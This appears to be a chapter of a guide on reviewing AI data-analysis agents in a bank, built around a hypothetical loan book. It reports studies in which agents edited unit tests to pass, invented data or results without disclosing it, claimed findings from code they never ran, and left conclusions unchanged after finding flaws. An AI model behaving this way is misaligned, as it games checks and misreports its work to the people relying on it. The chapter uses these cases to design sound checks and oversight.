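In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the design with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The agents tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, whereas Menkveld and colleagues estimate that theirs used about 27 years of human work.

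The agents also disagreed with each other, often because of a single choice. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the period. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates, and agents that made the same choice got nearly identical results. A lender faces a similar choice when it measures defaults by number of loans or by amount owed.

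Agents can also agree because they default to the same method. All 150 agents estimated trends with the same type of regression, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao's instructions may have encouraged this. Methods also differed between models. Every Opus agent measured market efficiency with one family of measures, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used another. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 Codex agents as a check, 34 of them counted volume in shares, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 1.7 points, against 10.7 for the Claude agents. A bank that ran only Codex would see close agreement and could mistake it for certainty.

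Written comments from other AI agents led 42% of the agents to change their measures, but the spread of the estimates stayed almost the same. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80–99% within the groups that converged. Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to copying. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, which is hard to explain as a response to better arguments. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents found and copied each other's files. Some of the convergence among human teams could also have been imitation, since they too saw the best-rated papers.

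The pattern also appears outside finance. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares human and AI analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. It classifies 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the AI analyses as concluding that they do. The human conclusions were spread more evenly than the AI conclusions, which clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no.

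*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models that wrote data-analysis code and found that the same model's results could differ between runs with the same prompt and settings. One cause was how the code sorted records with equal dates, which changed which record counted as a person's first. A bank could have the same problem when it looks for each borrower's first missed payment. The models wrote their code in one attempt, so agents that can run and revise their code may behave differently.

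Gao and Xiao also turned this variation into a method for testing conclusions. One agent lists the choices in a published study, another rejects the indefensible options, and a third runs a large set of the remaining combinations. They applied it to ten published studies, at a cost of $28 to $96 each. The alternative analyses usually found an effect in the published direction, but for seven of the studies, fewer than a third found a statistically significant effect in that direction. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The ten studies were not a random sample, and AI agents decided which alternatives were defensible, so these percentages are best used to identify choices that need a closer look.

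### Asking an agent for the answer you want

Better models may reduce mistakes in method without making agents harder to influence. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the ability to find the right answer from the willingness to base it on the evidence, and argues that a reliable analysis needs both.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how much instructions can shift the result. They ran four models nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. They gave some agents neutral instructions and told others that the hypothesis was plausible or that it was implausible. They told two more groups to look for analyses that supported it, one of them in strong terms.

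With the strongest instructions, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than when the prompt described it as implausible. Describing it as plausible made only a modest difference. A manager probably does little harm by mentioning that segment B seems to be improving, but an agent asked to find evidence of the improvement may well report some.

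An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected 23% of runs with neutral instructions and 57% of runs with the strongest instructions. Removing these runs narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. Many of the remaining analyses were defensible individually, and the bias came from which ones the agent chose to report. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) suggests also examining individual choices across many runs to see which options recur and whether they are sound.

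The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models tested, all of which are now out of date. Its runs had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. It may have produced the best analyses, but an auditor could also be more likely to accept work that resembles its own.

### Conclusions that go beyond the calculation

A report can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct number. Suppose the lender sends payment reminders to 1,000 borrowers, all in segment B. Of these, 7% default, against 2.6% of the other 9,000 borrowers. An agent could write that reminders nearly triple the risk of default. That causal claim is wrong because the lender chose riskier borrowers for the reminders. The 1,000 borrowers in segment B who got no reminder also default at 7%, so these illustrative figures show no effect.

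Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, 10% of its runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt included an instruction to select supporting results, 90% reached that conclusion, though the distribution of estimates hardly changed. When the prompt included a researcher's anti-immigration views but no such instruction, the agents' methods changed but their overall estimates and conclusions did not.

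The reports differed in how they drew conclusions from the estimates. An analyst can set a rule in advance, for example that the data support the hypothesis if four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under pressure, Claude Code tended to leave out such a rule instead of loosening it. Recalculating the numbers would not reveal the omission. A reviewer would have to ask what result would have led the agent to the opposite conclusion, and whether the report mentions the estimates that point that way.

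Human analysts have a similar weakness. For comparison, Alizadeh and colleagues used an earlier study in which 73 human teams worked with the same data. The share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in those teams' written conclusions.

In the worst case, an agent states a conclusion without doing any calculation. In early trials, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results. Others repeated published findings they had learned in training instead of analysing the data. The researchers added the auditor partly for this reason.

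### Deloitte's invented references

A report can contain invented references even when people did the main analysis. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The final report was dated 4 July 2025.

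Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed multiple errors in the report. On 22 August, the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four academic sources that appeared to be wrong. Two were books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, and the others were articles attributed to Carolyn Adams and Terry Carney. Five days later, the newspaper also asked about the court cases the report cited, according to correspondence released by DEWR (2025).

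Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which Australia's Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom of information law. DEWR had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for two publishing tasks. One was shortening a summary of a court case. The other was completing draft citations according to a style guide, for which the team gave the tool its complete source list. Deloitte confirmed that the AI tools had introduced errors into the footnotes and reference list, and its further review found more inaccurate output.

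The errors may have got through because completing citations sounds like clerical work. If a draft citation lacks a title or page number and the source list doesn't supply it, a language model can easily make one up in the correct format. An agent that drafts a credit memo also has to fill in its references, though the tools in this case were not running the whole review as an agent might.

The corrected report removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewrote the reference list, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an *Australian Financial Review* article. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. Readers cannot use wrong references to check the legal argument, but these errors do not prove that the findings about the system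 were wrong. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

Deloitte's accounts of its review differ somewhat. In the September letter, the firm wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI output, corrected some errors and missed others. In an apology to DEWR on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Both statements could be true if the review took place but fell short of the firm's own rules. Everyone on the team had been trained to check AI output against the source material.

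## Automatic checks before a person looks

An automatic check is a test that software applies to an agent's work before a person sees it. The oldest ones come from bookkeeping and need no AI. A program can count the rows before and after a join, or compare a total with the general ledger, which holds the bank's official accounts. It can also reject values outside an allowed range, run the analysis twice, or recalculate the result using a separate method.

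In the hypothetical loan book, an inner join dropped 1,000 unsecured loans. A row count catches the error because 10,000 loans went in and 9,000 came out. The check takes a line or two of code and can stop the run before the agent calculates an expected loss of $2.07 million. Comparing the joined table with the ledger also catches the error, because the table adds up to $180 million instead of $200 million.

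Neither check detects the error if the join also lists 1,000 segment A loans twice, because the duplicates offset the lost loans in both the row count and the total owed. Counting distinct loan numbers reveals the error, since only 9,000 are left. Reconciling each segment separately also reveals it, because segment A totals $180 million instead of $160 million and segment B totals $20 million instead of $40 million.

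| Illustrative error | Expected loss (correct: $2.70 million) | Row count | Total against ledger | Separate recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join drops 1,000 segment B loans | $2.07 million | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Join also duplicates 1,000 segment A loans | $2.25 million | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Simple average of the two PDs | $4.05 million | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
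| Segment A's PD used for segment B | $1.80 million | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the PDs come from an approved table |
| Default counted at 60 days | $3.78 million | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the definition comes from the lender's policy |

The recalculation works best, but only if it starts from the original loan table. A recalculation that starts from the joined table will reproduce the same $2.07 million.

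The errors a range check catches depend on how wide the range is. A rule that flags any change of more than 20% from last quarter's $2.70 million would catch four of the five errors but miss the duplicated loans, which lower the estimate by 17%. It would also flag a correct report in any quarter when expected losses rose by 25%.

Small differences can matter if they are all in the same direction. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, had agents reproduce 14 published X-ray measurements. All 14 agreed with the published values to within three standard errors, but all ten figures for the strength of polarisation were below the published values, by 0.2 to 2.4 standard errors. The agents reported this pattern but did not find its cause. A bank that accepts small differences between its reports and the ledger should check whether the reported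 figures are always lower.

Running the same code again finds results that vary by chance, but it misses consistent errors, such as a faulty join that drops the same 1,000 loans every time. Having the agent write the analysis again tests more of its choices, though the versions can match because agents tend to make the same choices. Zhou also recommends checking that the program behaves as a correct one should. For example, splitting the data and combining the parts should not change the result. A tester can also run the program on artificial data with a known answer, such as ten invented loans whose expected loss someone has worked out by hand.

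The agent must not be able to change the checks. Zhou cites an experiment in which the unit tests contradicted the task description, so a correct program would fail them. The strongest model still passed in 54% of the tasks, sometimes by editing the tests. Zhou's pipeline therefore keeps the checking code where the agents can't reach it.

Letting the agent report failure also helps. In another experiment that Zhou cites, seven models received empty or insufficient data. They used made-up data without disclosing it in 20.6% of runs when the instructions forbade them to report failure, and in 3.2% when they could report it. Even when they could report failure, they made up data in more than half of the runs, but they nearly always disclosed it, and software can search for such disclosures.

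### Checking each operation as it runs

Row counts and ledger totals test the data at a few fixed points. RADAR, a system Yan and colleagues built, checks the operations an agent proposes during the analysis.

RADAR first makes a card for each file. The card describes the file's contents, lists where each part is, such as a sheet in a workbook, and notes whether the software inspected the whole file or only a sample. When a question arrives, a language model chooses the groups of files that seem relevant. RADAR then gives the agent rows and passages from those groups, with their locations. The agent can still open any file in a chosen group, even if RADAR has shown it nothing from that file.

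The agent then uses eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a database query. Each type has a fixed form. For a query, the agent has to name the input tables and the output table, and RADAR records the columns and row count of the result. A later query that uses this table can be checked against the record. The agent can also run ordinary Python code, which is probably harder to check this way.

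Before a query runs, RADAR checks it for conflicts with what it has recorded. It rejects a column name that appears in none of the known tables. If a query combines two tables without specifying which rows match, RADAR prompts the agent to add a matching condition or confirm that every combination is intended. This check would have stopped the two top-five rankings from becoming a 25-row table.

RADAR can also reject a filter for a value that doesn't exist, such as "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". But a value missing from a sample may still appear further down the column, so RADAR rejects the filter only if it has a complete list of the column's values. The condition is:

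Complete(T, c) ⟺ 0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here T is the table, c is a text column in it, and d is the number of different values in the column, ignoring blanks. τ is the most values RADAR will list. L is the list it obtained by inspecting the column, |L| is its length, and |set(L)| is its length after removing repeats. The column must have at least one and at most τ different values, and L must contain each of them exactly once.

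In the country example, d is 2 and the list is "USA, Canada", so all three numbers in the second part equal 2. The list is complete, so RADAR rejects "United States" and shows the agent the two real values. If the column had 40 country names and the agent had seen only these two, |L| would be 2 and d would be 40. This check would then let the query through, because "United States" could be among the other 38.

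When RADAR rejects a query, it returns the conflict, the evidence for it and hints for a correction. The agent revises the query, and the new version goes through the same checks. If a query runs but gives a suspicious result, such as a join that returns no rows, RADAR adds a diagnosis and leaves the decision to the agent, since an empty table can be correct. If a query crashes, a language model may try to repair it. RADAR rejects any repair that uses different data sources, and it keeps both versions in the record.

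### What RADAR caught and missed

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR on the same 1,054 tasks, using the same DeepSeek model for both.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Undelivered answers | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Transformation errors, same basis | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Scope or selection errors, same basis | 17.6% | 15.6% |

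Silent errors fell by 29%, and RADAR also delivered more answers. The second result matters because a system could easily reduce its silent errors by refusing difficult tasks. Even with the checks, RADAR took 89 seconds per task on KramaBench, compared with 307 for DS-STAR, and cost a third as much to run. Accuracy fell on one group, the easy financial tasks in DABStep, from 86.1% to 80.6%, but rose on the hard ones from 22.8% to 47.1%.

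RADAR still made a silent error in 27% of all tasks. The true figure may be higher, because the audit covered only answers that scored zero, and a partly correct answer can also contain a silent error.

Transformation errors fell by more than two thirds, but scope errors hardly fell and now make up over half of the remaining errors. This is probably because a faulty transformation often leaves evidence in the tables, such as a missing matching condition, while a scope error can be a valid operation on the wrong rows. For example, a system change recoded 600 segment B loans as "B2", so the complete list of segments is now A, B and B2. A filter for "B" passes RADAR's check because "B" exists, and nothing in the column shows that the request also covered B2.

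The join that drops 1,000 loans has a proper matching condition, so none of the query checks that Yan and colleagues describe would reject it. RADAR would record that 10,000 rows went in and 9,000 came out, but the agent would have to notice the difference. A bank could add a fixed rule that stops any join that loses loans.

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data agents, describes another cause of silent failure besides vague requests. An agent that is unsure what a column means often picks one meaning, and later steps use that guess as fact. Both problems leave the code valid, so a check on the code won't catch them.

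Yan and colleagues also removed parts of RADAR to see what each contributed. When the agent started with only basic information about the files, silent errors rose from 289 to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made. When they kept the starting evidence but turned off the checks, feedback and repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. Showing the agent the right evidence at the start therefore seems to matter at least as much as checking its operations. But on DABStep, removing the checks lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for removing the evidence. A bank's calculations may be closer to DABStep, which has long chains of steps on financial data, than to the other benchmarks.

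### Comparing the stated calculation with the executed one

An agent can describe one calculation and run another. For example, its report may say that it excluded closed accounts when its query included them. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes that the agent write an "execution contract" before or alongside the query. This is a short structured record of the tables, join, filters, grouping and formula the agent intends to use. Software compares the contract with the query, then compares the query's result with the written answer.

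For the loan book, the contract might specify a left join on the loan number and a 90-day definition of default. A query with an inner join would violate the contract, so the software could stop it without knowing the correct expected loss.

By default, the agent should commit to its plan before it sees any data values. Otherwise it could invent a justification for whatever the query returned. Dutta and Moharir allow exceptions for work such as finding outliers, and they did not test this rule.

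They call the recorded computation a trace. It has integrity if it meets seven conditions:

- It states the choices needed to answer the request.
- It contains something that software can run or check.
- It uses only tables and columns that exist.
- It performs the operations that the user asked for.
- It gives the same result when someone runs it again on the same data.
- It supports the written answer.
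- It lets a reviewer inspect the calculation and its assumptions.

The experiment scored only the conditions that software could check directly. It tested one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 database questions from a public benchmark, using three kinds of prompt.

| What the model wrote | Correct answers | Traces that passed | Correct answers with a failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 39 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
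| Plain-language summary, then query | 22 | 43 | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Contract, then query | 24 | 40 | 11 of 24 (46%) |

About half of the correct answers came from calculations that failed the check. Some of these answers were probably right by luck. For example, a query that doesn't exclude closed accounts gives the right total until the first account closes. Other calculations may have been sound, because the checker can fail a valid query written differently from the reference.

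The contract did not clearly help. With so few correct answers, the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (26–67% for the contract and 36–79% for the summary).

A trace that passes but leads to a wrong answer is more worrying for a reviewer. With the query-only prompt, only 9 of the 39 passing traces had a correct answer. Across all three prompts, about three quarters of the passing traces led to answers the benchmark marked wrong. Some of those questions may have had more than one defensible answer, but a pass is evidently weak evidence that the answer is right.

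A bank would also lack the correct reference query that the experiment's checker had for each question. For a new analysis, it could only compare the agent's contract with the agent's query. If both used 60 days, the check would find no mismatch, even if 60 days was wrong.

Zhou uses a narrower rule to block numbers that an agent makes up while writing a report. Each number must appear in the recorded output of an approved tool or in the original request, or the report must give its location in a cited paper. Output from failed runs or artificial data does not count. The $2.07 million would still pass because a tool calculated it. Zhou's software also doesn't look up numbers in the cited papers, so a wrong number with a page reference could get through.

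### Review by a second language model

Fixed checks find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. A language model can read the code and compare it with the request, so it may find others. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) gives examples from statistical projects that AI agents reviewed. In one disease model, the code ran normally but counted recoveries where it should have counted new infections. Other projects silently dropped observations or assumed 365 trading days a year instead of about 252. Some reports contained results that did not match their code's output.

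A reviewing model's findings depend on its instructions. In the same work, an agent with course guidance objected in about 13 of 16 projects that the analysis lacked a comparison with simpler models, while an agent without that guidance raised this as a main finding in none of them. A bank would therefore need to give the model the bank's own standards, including its definition of default.

Zhou measured how much review by a second model adds to automatic checks. The checks run new analysis code repeatedly and search it for placeholder functions and for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results. Zhou planted 65 defects, and the checks stopped 18. A model from a different company then reviewed the code and stopped 46 of the remaining 47.

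The same reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. If a reviewer like this checked 100 changes, 10 of them defective, it would reject nearly all of the 10 and about 52 of the 90 correct ones, so more than four in five rejections would be false alarms. Somebody has to check these rejections, which may take longer than reviewing the code in the first place.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to flag correct code as faulty. Even when they were right that code was faulty, they often named the wrong type of bug, so a developer who trusts the explanation could change the wrong line.

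Ordinary software is more reliable than a language model at checking rules that can be written as tests. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compares a fixed checker with two language-model judges on 553 seeded faults (errors planted on purpose), giving all three the same recorded evidence. The checker found all 553, one judge found 342, and the other, which had a calculator, found 319. The calculator made little difference partly because the judge rarely used its results. The checker probably found every fault because each broke a rule it could test, and it wouldn't do as well on a wrong definition that nobody had written a rule for.

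A review must also be able to stop the work. Zhou cites a study of 800 agent runs in which agents most often failed by finding a flaw in their own analysis and then reporting the conclusion unchanged. This happened in 82.5% of the analyses. Zhou's pipeline accepts new code only after it passes the automatic checks and the second model approves it.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

A second reviewer adds less if it makes the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different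 companies.

Shared errors affect models that act as judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked answers correct when both models had made the same error.

Polling many models doesn't prevent errors, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

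Models can agree on a wrong answer more easily in multiple-choice questions than in data analysis, because there are only a few ways to be wrong, so these percentages don't apply directly to a loan book. But models analyzing a loan book could still make the same mistake. If three models each write the most common kind of join, they all lose the same 1,000 loans and agree on $2.07 million.

One simple check is to have the same model review its work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote and reviewed the pieces. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was 28.6% for a review in a fresh session, 27.1% for one review in the original session, and 21.7% for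 a second review in the original session.

Repeating a review in the same conversation therefore looks like a poor use of time, but the small gap between a fresh review and a single self-review could be due to chance. The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage for the fresh review. Song withdrew the claim after finding that, in one self-review run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model. A run record that kept the raw output would have shown whether they did.

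Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used the same 150 errors to test reviewers from other companies. A fresh review by Claude plus one by an outside model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The two kinds of reviewer found partly different errors. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model tested, so the gain could come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

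On this evidence, a bank should care more about how capable the reviewing model is than about who made it, though a capable model from another company seems the safest choice. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors, although newer models may do better. Song's results also come from one author and one set of artifacts.

### Silent failures in one working system

The tests above use planted errors or benchmark tasks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a personal assistant in daily use, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and sending digests to its owner. By June 2026, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. Over eight weeks that spring, Wu documented 22 incidents in which it failed while every automatic indicator looked normal.

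A person reading the system's messages found about 70% of these failures. The clues were often vague, such as a digest that seemed shallow or the previous day's analysis not arriving.

In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and the program saved the error messages in place of extracts from the owner's notes. A language model then looked for themes in the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system sent the analysis out as a routine digest. An agent that writes credit reports could similarly turn a failed data download into a false account of a borrower.

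Automatic checks in this system were good at stopping known errors from returning but poor at finding new ones. Wu examined the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would have fully caught none and given a partial warning in two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to test for that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again.

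Checks can also fail silently. In Wu's system, 67 checks reported passes for months without running any code, because the program looked for their instructions in the wrong place. Wu discovered this after breaking something on purpose to test a new check, which did not flag the problem.

The longest failure, a broken backup, lasted 60 days for a similar reason. The diagnostic tools had no permission to read the disk and returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. Similarly, if a ledger reconciliation that lists unmatched loans can't open the ledger, it may return an empty list, which looks like a perfect match. A bank can guard against this by deleting 1,000 loans from a copy of the loan table and making sure the checks stop the run.

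Wu's figures come from one system, which does no risk analysis. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped to build the system, classified the incidents themselves, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu counted only failures that had got past the automatic checks, so the 70% doesn't measure how many errors such checks stop. The figures also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet. The owner was unusually attentive, setting aside half an hour a week to read the system's output as a user would.

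## Where to place human review, and what supervisors expect

Automatic checks can stop a join that loses loans, but they miss errors that nobody has written a test for. A bank therefore also needs review steps, where a person must examine the work before it continues. Reviewers' time is expensive, so the bank has to choose where to use it.

A person can review the agent's plan, the data it assembled, its method, its result, or the release of the finished report. The costs in this table are illustrative and assume a reviewer costs $75 an hour.

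| Review of | What the reviewer sees | What is still easy to change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Proposed definitions, sources and steps | Everything | $75 |
| Assembled data | Joined tables, row counts, totals by segment | Sources, filters and joins | $150 |
| Method | Code, formulas and the alternatives the agent tried | The calculation | $300 |
| Result | Draft report with numbers, charts and conclusions | Wording and presentation | $450 |
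| Release | Final version, approvals and list of recipients | Whether, when and to whom the report goes | $75 |

A plan review takes little effort because the agent hasn't done anything yet. If the plan for the hypothetical loan book counts a loan as defaulted after 60 days, the reviewer can change this to 90 days with one edit. But the reviewer can't see that a join will drop 1,000 unsecured loans, because the joined table doesn't exist yet. The agent may also depart from its plan.

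A data review comes after the join and before the calculation. The reviewer sees that 1,000 loans are missing, all from segment B. Someone who knows that the lender makes unsecured loans will probably guess the cause quickly, and the agent can repeat the join before anything depends on it.

A method review takes longer because the reviewer has to read code. It is the best stage for catching a simple average that should have been a weighted one. The reviewer can also see whether an agent tried 20 versions of an analysis and kept the best, but only if the run record includes the other 19.

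A reviewer who checks the result sees what the decision-makers will see, including any conclusion that goes beyond the numbers. Errors from earlier stages are harder to find at this point. An expected loss of $2.07 million looks normal, so the reviewer has to trace it from the report back to the data to discover that it should be $2.70 million. The agent then has to redo the calculation, the charts and the text.

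The release is the last chance to stop a report. The reviewer can check that the right people approved this version, but has little time to check the analysis. If an error is found after the finance department has posted the allowance, the bank has to correct its accounts as well as the report.

### VIDEE, an interface for editing an agent's plan

Reviewers can correct a plan more easily if they can see and edit each step. *VIDEE* (Lee, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that lets them do this for plans to analyze text, such as customer comments or news articles.

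They first tested Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without such an interface. In ten sessions, they gave it 2,000 news articles and a request. Four sessions involved a single task, such as listing the people named in the articles, and six required a chain of tasks. In three of those six, the agent never ran the code it had written but reported findings as if it had. In one report, it wrote that the articles mentioned Anthony Fauci 156 times, a number it had made up.

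In another session, the agent joined all 2,000 articles into one text and cut it off at a million characters, leaving only 500 to 700 articles. Nothing warned the user. In a third session, it ran a trial on 50 articles and presented the output as the full analysis. Lee and colleagues argue that a chat window makes such mistakes hard to notice. The model is now old, and the researchers scored the sessions themselves, but cutting off the text is the same kind of error as a join that drops loans.

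VIDEE divides the work into three stages:

- **Decomposition.** The user describes a goal, and an agent looks for a plan. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores branches of possible next steps, scores them and puts more effort into the promising ones. The user watches the branches grow and can redirect the search or change how the agent scores them. The plan consists of steps that a non-specialist can understand, such as "sentiment analysis".
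- **Execution.** A second agent turns each step into one or more specific operations, with a method, settings and a data format. The user inspects the operations and runs them one at a time, and can change the settings before each run.
- **Evaluation.** A language model scores the output of each operation against criteria written in ordinary language. The user can write these criteria or accept suggested ones, and sees the scores as charts.

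Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a junior analyst who wants to find themes in customer comments. She chooses a three-step plan, which the system turns into six operations. One operation prompts a language model to judge customers' attitudes, and she can edit the prompt to name the attitudes she cares about.

A similar interface for the loan book could show "join loans to collateral" as one operation, with the row counts before and after it. The reviewer could change the type of join and rerun only that operation and the ones after it. This would combine a plan review with a data review without requiring the reviewer to read the whole program.

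The design has some weaknesses for a bank. VIDEE is for entry-level analysts, who may not recognise a poor plan. The scores come from a language model, which can make the same mistakes as the agent it is judging. Running every operation by hand also takes time, which may be reasonable for a new analysis but not for a report that the agent repeats every night.

### What a review step is worth

A bank can estimate whether a review step is worth its cost:

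Value of a review step = chance of error × share of errors caught × loss avoided − cost

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent's join drops the 1,000 unsecured loans. The error lowers the estimate by $630,000. The lender loses money by acting on the wrong estimate, for example by pricing new loans too low and later correcting its accounts, but it doesn't lose the $630,000 itself, because the estimate doesn't change how many borrowers default. Suppose the lender loses $60,000. Before any review, the error then costs an average of 5% of $60,000, or $3,000, per run.

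| Illustrative review step | Chance of error | Share caught | Average loss avoided | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data review | 5% | 80% | $2,400 | $150 | $2,250 |
| Final review, with no data review | 5% | 30% | $900 | $450 | $450 |
| Final review, after a data review | 1% | 30% | $180 | $450 | −$270 |

The final review here checks the result, and it is worth $450 if nobody has checked the data. A data review cuts the chance that the error remains from 5% to 1%, so the final review then costs $270 more than it saves. The data review alone is worth $2,250, and the two together are worth $1,980.

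This calculation covers only one error, so it isn't enough reason for the lender to drop the final review. Suppose there is also a 4% chance that the report draws a conclusion its numbers don't support, which would cost $40,000. A data review can't catch this error. If a final review catches it half the time, that saves another $800 on average, which makes the final review worth $530 when it follows a data review. To judge a review step, a bank has to add up the average savings from every error the step might catch, then subtract the step's cost once.

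The answer also depends on the catch rates, which most banks don't know. If the data review catches fewer than half of the errors, rather than 80%, the final review is worth its cost even for the faulty join. Even experts miss planted errors, so a bank shouldn't assume a high catch rate without testing it.

An automatic row count also changes the calculation. If it stops nine in ten faulty joins before the data review, the chance of error falls to 0.5%, and reviewing the data for this error is worth only $90. The reviewer can then spend more time on questions that software can't answer, such as whether the lender's policy counts defaults at 90 days.

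The cost of review should include the time spent on false alarms and the delay while a report waits for its reviewer. Catching an error late also avoids less of the loss, because the agent and the bank's staff have to redo more work.

### How many errors two reviews miss

Out of 100 faulty joins, the data review misses 20. If the final review is equally likely to catch any error, it finds 30% of those 20, or 6, and 14 get through. The same result comes from multiplying the two miss rates:

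20% × 70% = 14%

This multiplication is valid only if the two reviews are independent, meaning that an error the data review missed is no harder than average for the final review to catch. In practice, such errors are often harder to catch. If both reviewers compare the loan table with the same faulty extract from the ledger, both will find that the totals match. In the worst case, the final review catches only errors that the data review already caught, so all 20 that the data review missed get through and the final review is worth minus $450.

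The reviews can also complement each other. Even if the final reviewer caught every faulty join that the data reviewer missed, the final review would be worth only $150 for this error, because the data reviewer leaves so few to catch.

Together, the two reviews therefore miss 14% of errors if they are independent, and can miss as many as 20% if they tend to miss the same ones. A bank can probably reduce the overlap by giving the reviewers different evidence. For example, one could check the joined table against the ledger while the other recalculates the expected loss for a few loans from their original contracts.

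### When to send a run to a reviewer

Reviewing every run at every stage would cost too much, so a bank needs triggers, which are conditions that send a run to a person. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft advice titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It includes several triggers for AI agents, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people originally set.

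Materiality is the most obvious trigger for human review, since a large error usually does more harm than a small one. The FSB gives the example of requiring human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value. For an analysis, a trigger based on how much the result changes can miss errors that make the change look small. Suppose the lender reviews any scenario that adds more than $100,000 to expected loss. In the earlier stress scenario for segment B, the correct run adds $180,000 and is reviewed, but the run in which the agent misreads one percentage point as one percent adds only $12,600 and isn't. It would be safer to base the trigger on the $40 million that segment B borrowers owe, which doesn't depend on the agent's calculation.

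A bank should also require a review before any action that it can't easily undo. A wrong number in a draft may take an hour to fix, but a wrong refusal letter is harder to put right because the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by the time the lender notices. Other errors can be corrected in the records after they have already had an effect. For example, the finance department can correct an allowance next quarter, but investors will already have seen the wrong profit.

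Software can detect some departures from scope by comparing the run record with a list of permitted sources and tools. If an agent is supposed to estimate PDs from the loan table but opens the customer complaints database, the run should stop until someone reviews it. The FSB recommends watching for such access because it can mean the agent is misusing its tools or gradually expanding its task. An access log won't show that an agent read the right table but counted defaults at 60 days. The bank can catch that error only if it wrote the 90-day definition into the plan.

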